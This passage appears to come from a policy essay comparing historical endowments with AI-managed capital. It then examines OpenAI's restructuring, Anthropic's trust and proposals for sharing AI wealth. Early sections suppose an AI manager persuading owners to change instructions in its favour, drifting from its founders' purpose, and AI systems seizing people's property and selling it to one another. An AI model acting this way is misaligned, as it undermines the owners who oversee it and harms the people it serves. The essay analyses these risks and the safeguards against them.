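A mutawalli who stole usually stole from one waqf, which left the beneficiaries of other waqfs no worse off. A single AI system could manage money for millions of people, so one flaw in its training might lose money for all of them at once. The developer could also correct the flaw everywhere, if somebody found it in time.

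### Instructions and drift in a faster world

An owner who can't follow her manager's work might try to protect herself with strict instructions, as many founders did. In the earlier comparison, strict rules would work better than discretion for less than two years if the prescribed service lost 10 percent of its usefulness each year. Millidge expects AI to create new kinds of capital, so a fund that could hold only today's kinds might be like a waqf that had to keep an unproductive farm.

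Mutawallis and qadis sometimes bent a founder's rules when the rules stopped making sense, but AI managers might not. Trammell and Patel note that it may be much easier to commit an AI system to a fixed policy than a human being. They expect wealthy families to use such commitments to stop their heirs from spending too quickly. Kuran's static perpetuity could then become much stricter than it was in practice under the Ottomans. Living owners can avoid this by keeping the right to change their instructions, but the manager might then persuade them to make changes in its favour.

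An endowment's purpose could also drift faster under AI managers. In the earlier model, boards that changed every ten years took a century to lose about two-thirds of their agreement with the founder. If a new AI system replaced the manager every year and drifted as far as each new board did, the same loss would take ten years. Assadi thinks the first AI systems will be fairly easy to align with human wishes, but that later ones will drift as people and AI systems create new versions and copy the successful ones. This is partly why he wants property rights as a second line of defence.

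Owners could keep an exact copy of the first AI manager and compare its decisions with those of its successors. Founders had no such remedy. After Simon Guggenheim died, his trustees could not ask him what he would have done. The comparison would work best on simple questions, such as whether the owners were still receiving the promised share of profits. On harder questions, the old system might no longer be able to interpret what the new one was doing. The copy would also retain any mistakes from its original training.

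### Could fear of being next stop a seizure?

The priest Jean-Sifrein Maury made much the same argument as Assadi when he defended the French Church's property in 1789, and lost. The state took the hospitals' property a few years later, just as the English Crown had seized the chantries after the monasteries. Other endowments were right to fear that they might be next, but their fear did not stop the first seizure.

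The first seizure also did not destroy confidence in all property. The buyers of English monastic land trusted the government that had just robbed the monks because they did not expect it to rob them too. Owning the land then gave them a strong reason to defend the seizure. AI systems might likewise take property from people and sell it to other AI systems, which would then have a reason to defend the sale.

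The judges who resisted the Mamluk seizures in Egypt are better evidence for Assadi's argument. The fear of losing property seems to deter seizures best when the people who feel it are powerful and act together. The weaker AI systems in Assadi's argument would have to be strong enough to threaten the others and see an attack on people as a danger to themselves.

People who own AI-run capital might be able to defend it better than the monks defended their land. They could make up a large part of the population, and while elections still mattered they could vote against a seizure. They could also move some kinds of capital abroad, which the monks could not do with land. Trammell and Patel point out that investors might even move capital into international waters or outer space. That would protect it from seizure by a government but also make it harder for a court to force the manager to pay.

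People who own nothing would have different interests. Trammell and Patel want heavy taxes on capital because they see almost no other way to limit inequality in a fully automated economy. Even with perfectly secure property rights, the teacher's neighbour would starve if nobody gave him anything. A tax that funded an income for him would help, but the French hospitals' patients gained nothing when the state took the property that had supported them. How a government uses the money therefore matters as much as how much it takes.

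### Why idle beneficiaries were paid

Endowments supported many people who gave nothing in return. The Hebron founder's descendants did not have to work for their house, and pilgrims in Jerusalem did not have to work for their soup. Chantry priests said masses for founders who had been dead for generations. Some of these arrangements lasted for centuries, though they should have ended quickly if owners were safe only while they were useful.

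Several things seem to have protected the beneficiaries, and none of them required a beneficiary to work. Mutawallis, priests and other staff were paid from the same income as the beneficiaries and would have lost it if the endowment had closed. Rulers wanted to look pious and had often founded endowments themselves. Some beneficiaries were powerful or had powerful friends. Judges could enforce the founder's deed without asking whether the beneficiaries deserved the money.

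Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests another. The sultan may have had no use for a particular pilgrim, but he needed millions of people like him to farm, fight and pay taxes, so he had reason to avoid angering them. The managers and judges were also human, and might share the beneficiaries' faith or know their families. We can't tell from the history of endowments how much this mattered, because no ruler has ever been able to do without people.

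AI managers might have some of the same reasons to keep paying. If they owned property under the same laws as people, they could lose it if those laws collapsed, as the clerics lost their income when states took over the waqfs. Training an AI manager to care about the owners might partly replace piety as a motive. But the people who lived on an endowment often both defended it and took money from it. The rich families who drew income from Hurrem's waqf in Jerusalem had good reason to keep it going, but not to leave more of its income for the poor.

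## Charities and trusts that already hold AI capital

At two leading AI companies, trustees already hold power on the public's behalf. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, owns about a quarter of the company that makes ChatGPT and appoints its directors. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a trust elects most of the board. People still run both companies, so these cases can show how well the law protects absent beneficiaries, but not how an AI manager would treat them.

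### How OpenAI's charity became a shareholder

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation in Delaware. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity, although only Delaware's voters can replace her.

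In 2019 OpenAI's charity set up a profit-making arm to raise money. It capped investors' returns, at up to 100 times their stake for the earliest ones, and anything above the caps was to go to the charity. In 2024 OpenAI planned a restructuring that would have ended the charity's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October and worked with California's, Rob Bonta. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders petitioned Bonta to protect the charity's assets. Such groups usually lack standing to sue, so petitioning him was one of their few options.

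In October 2025 OpenAI's profit-making arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The charity kept control, and the caps on investors' returns ended. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, the charity then held about 26 percent of the company and Microsoft held 27 percent.

These terms are better for the charity than the old caps if OpenAI does fairly well, and worse if it does extraordinarily well. Suppose the caps had let investors and staff take a total of $1 trillion. If the company eventually paid out $1 trillion, the charity would have received nothing under the caps, but would get $260 billion from a 26 percent share. If the company paid out $10 trillion, the charity would have received $9 trillion under the caps, but would now get $2.6 trillion. It would get the same amount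 under both arrangements if the payout were about $1.35 trillion. The charity also has rights to further shares, which would narrow the gap. Even so, it gave up the most money in the future where AI does nearly all the work, when people without capital would need it most.

### The attorneys general's conditions

Both attorneys general agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring in return for written commitments, many of which overlap, and neither took OpenAI to court. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. It holds this power through a special class of shares, so it does not need to own most of the company. The company must have the same mission as the foundation, and on safety and security its directors may consider only that mission, not the shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the foundation's board can stop the release of a model. Its chair,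 the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.

In a memorandum with OpenAI, the California Attorney General (2025) also obtained better tools for supervising the foundation. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or any loss of its right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a deal at the foundation's expense, which should help because most charity supervisors are short of staff. His office can also meet the company's senior managers every quarter.

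The conditions have gaps. The attorney general gets advance notice but no veto, so he might have to persuade a court to stop a deal. The foundation's board can give up the foundation's special shares and the control they carry. Most of its members may also sit on the company's board, so they would in effect be supervising themselves. Delaware required only that at least two of them, including Kolter, be off the company's board within a year. Those who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties, but the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it.

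### Whether the change served the charity's purpose

OpenAI argued that it needed far more money to pursue its mission, and that investors providing that much wanted ordinary shares. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), it wrote that the petitioners had serious misconceptions about its charitable focus.

The foundation is richer on paper. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the *New York Times*, reports that the foundation had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025 and held $167 billion by the end of the year, nearly all of it in OpenAI shares and rights to shares. This comparison overstates what the charity gained from the restructuring, because the $14 million excludes the control it already had over the business and its claim to any profits above the caps.

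The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.02 percent of its year-end assets. An American private foundation of that size would generally have to spend over $8 billion a year, but the OpenAI Foundation does not have that legal status. The restructuring finished only in October, so 2025 is a poor guide to its future giving. TMTPost, a Chinese technology news site, reported in December 2026 that the foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in the previous eight months.

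Critics doubt that the foundation really controls the company. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The charity's board did try once, in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but most of the staff threatened to leave and he was back within a week. The attorneys general have since strengthened the board's formal powers, but they can't make staff or investors accept its decisions.

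The foundation's wealth could also make it a more timid supervisor. If it stopped a profitable model and OpenAI's share price fell by 10 percent, the foundation's existing shares would lose about $14 billion, more than 300 times what it gave away in 2025. In June 2026 OpenAI confidentially filed for a possible stock-market listing (Wehner 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). After a listing, the foundation's directors would see within minutes how much a safety decision had reduced the value of its shares.

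### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million. He later sued the company, Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, for breach of charitable trust. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the restructuring to a museum gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos, the Daily Journal reported. Musk wanted the court to undo the company's profit-making structure and award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust, according to Fortune (2026).

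On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Elon Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case. She said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding (Michigan Public (2026)). She also dismissed a claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust.

The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. It let a donor take his claim to trial, but The Next Web points out that the verdict also left open whether donors to nonprofit AI labs have standing to challenge such a conversion. Molo plans to appeal.

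Musk had the money to sue and, as the owner of a competing AI company, a commercial reason to do so. OpenAI argued that he had tried to hire away its staff to build a rival, and that this should count against him. The jury did not need to consider this defence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

Time limits on lawsuits make slow drift especially hard to challenge. A donor who sues after the first small change has little to show a judge, but waiting until the change is obvious may be too late. The limits protect charities from old claims that witnesses no longer remember well. But they also mean that someone has to be watching from the start, and most of the people OpenAI was meant to benefit were not following its corporate structure in 2019.

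### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has always been a company, so it had no charity to convert. It created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has power over the board but no share of the profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to offer shares to the public, describes the trustees as financially disinterested. An OpenAI Foundation director may hesitate to lower the value of the charity's shares. Anthropic's trust has no such stake to protect, but it also has no money to give away.

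The trust has places for five trustees with experience in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Recent appointees include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. When Anthropic announced Cuéllar's appointment, it wrote that the existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", so the company has some influence over who supervises it. In Hawaii, by contrast, the probate court kept the Kamehameha Schools' chief executive off the committee that screens new trustees.

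The trust's power over the board has grown. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) says the trust would at first elect one of five directors and eventually three. By October 2026 it was entitled to elect four of seven. Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held three of those seats, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The fourth was empty, which left three directors on each side. Because the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties, the trust's directors could not outvote the others until the trustees filled that seat.

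Anthropic's filing creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The trust keeps the right to elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders will have 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. Employees will have a class of shares that lets them vote on a few specified matters.

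*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management. They can advise the company and replace its directors, but unlike the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, they can't order a model to be held back.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how secure the trust is. loops found nothing in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation that would let other shareholders override it. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock would require the trust's consent. But the trust agreement is not public, and loops assumes it lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

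If he is right, the trust resembles an endowment whose founders have kept the power to rewrite the deed. That could be useful while they are alive, because they can correct trustees who misunderstand their intentions. But it can't protect the public from the founders, who would be under the most pressure to put profits first. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left. After that, the main danger would be that the trustees, who choose their own successors, drift from the trust's purpose. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

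Anthropic also plans to give money to the public through a separate fund. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 percent of the company's shares to the fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might give to charities or pay groups such as workers who lose their jobs to AI directly. Anthropic chose to own the fund itself so that it could move between different forms of giving. But because the fund isn't an independent charity, it may escape much of the supervision that attorneys general give charities.

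### Proposals to share AI wealth

If the OpenAI Foundation divided its $167 billion equally among the world's 8.2 billion people, each would get about $20. Supporting people who had lost their wages would take much more money.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) survey the options for redistribution in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. Like Trammell and Patel, they expect nearly all income to go to the owners of capital after full automation. In their model, this happens because computers and robots become the scarcest input. The Gini coefficient for American share ownership is already above 0.9, compared with 0.42 for income before redistribution.

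Growiec and colleagues therefore favour either universal basic capital, which would give everyone some of the capital itself, or a universal basic income that the state pays from taxes on capital and raises as capital income grows. People who owned shares could sell them too cheaply or lose them to a dishonest manager, a danger that waqf founders tried to avoid by making property inalienable. They could not sell a basic income, but a government could cut it.

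Both policies also depend on where the capital is. Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality within a country is the same whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems take the gains. A country without AI companies might have little to tax or share out.

Altman combined elements of both policies in a 2021 essay, "Moore's Law for Everything". Each year, large companies would give an American Equity Fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value, and private landowners would pay it 2.5 percent of their land's value in cash. The fund would distribute money and shares to every adult citizen. After ten years, a company's original owners would still own about 78 percent of it (0.975^10).

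"The Windfall Clause", a 2020 report by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that AI companies voluntarily promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits, for example those above 1 percent of the world's annual economic output, a threshold now above $1 trillion. Signing would cost a company little, because it would probably never earn that much. But a company that did would have a strong reason to escape its promise, and perhaps enough power to do so.

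The table compares these proposals with the existing arrangements. The proposals leave many details open, so some of their entries are based on the most natural reading of each proposal.

| Arrangement | Who owns the property | Who manages it | Who supervises the manager | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | The foundation | Its board | The attorneys general of Delaware and California | All of humanity |
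| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trust, which holds one voting share with no right to profits | Trustees who choose their successors | The company and its stockholders, in part | Humanity, through the company's decisions |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic | Anthropic, through the fund | Anthropic's board | Charities or groups that the fund chooses |
| Universal basic capital | Each person | The owners or fund managers they use | The owners, regulators and courts | Each person |
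| American Equity Fund | The fund, then citizens as it pays out shares | A public body | Elected politicians and courts | Adult citizens |
| Windfall clause | The company, until it pays | A body that distributes the money | The courts, if the promise is a binding contract | People or causes that the body chooses |

### What beneficiaries could enforce

California's memorandum states that the OpenAI Foundation's directors owe duties to its "public beneficiaries". But only the attorney general and OpenAI are parties to it, and it gives no one else a right to enforce it. The public must rely on two elected officials who have many other cases. Those officials did make OpenAI abandon its original plan, which the petitioners could not have done alone.

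Suing the companies would be harder still. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must weigh the public's interests but owe no duty to individual members of the public, and only stockholders can sue over how the directors strike this balance. Those suing must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. After Anthropic lists, 200 people who each bought $10,000 of its ordinary shares could reach that threshold. But they would be suing as investors, and people too poor to buy shares would depend on them to act.

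They would probably lose anyway, because the law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision, unless no sensible person would have approved it. In July 2026 a Delaware court dismissed a complaint by stockholders of a lending company whose two largest lenders had taken control, according to Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026). The court held that directors of a public benefit corporation need not get the highest price when they sell control. This helps a board that wants to refuse a rich but dangerous buyer, but it also makes it easier for directors to defend a bad decision by pointing to the public good. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly (ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's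 benefit* (2026)).

Under the Long-Term Benefit Trust's original design, Anthropic and stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough could enforce its terms, but the public could not. The public has even less power over the company's fund. The board decides whether to add shares beyond the first 5 percent, so anyone who hopes for a payment depends on the company's goodwill.

A public wealth fund could give people a stronger claim, depending on how the law defined that claim. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for it, and each person received $1,022. A state senator and two former legislators sued, but Alaska's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the dividend had to compete in the yearly budget like any other spending. Residents could still vote, and in 2018 they elected a governor who had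 promised to restore the full dividend. The legislature has still mostly paid less than the old formula would provide.
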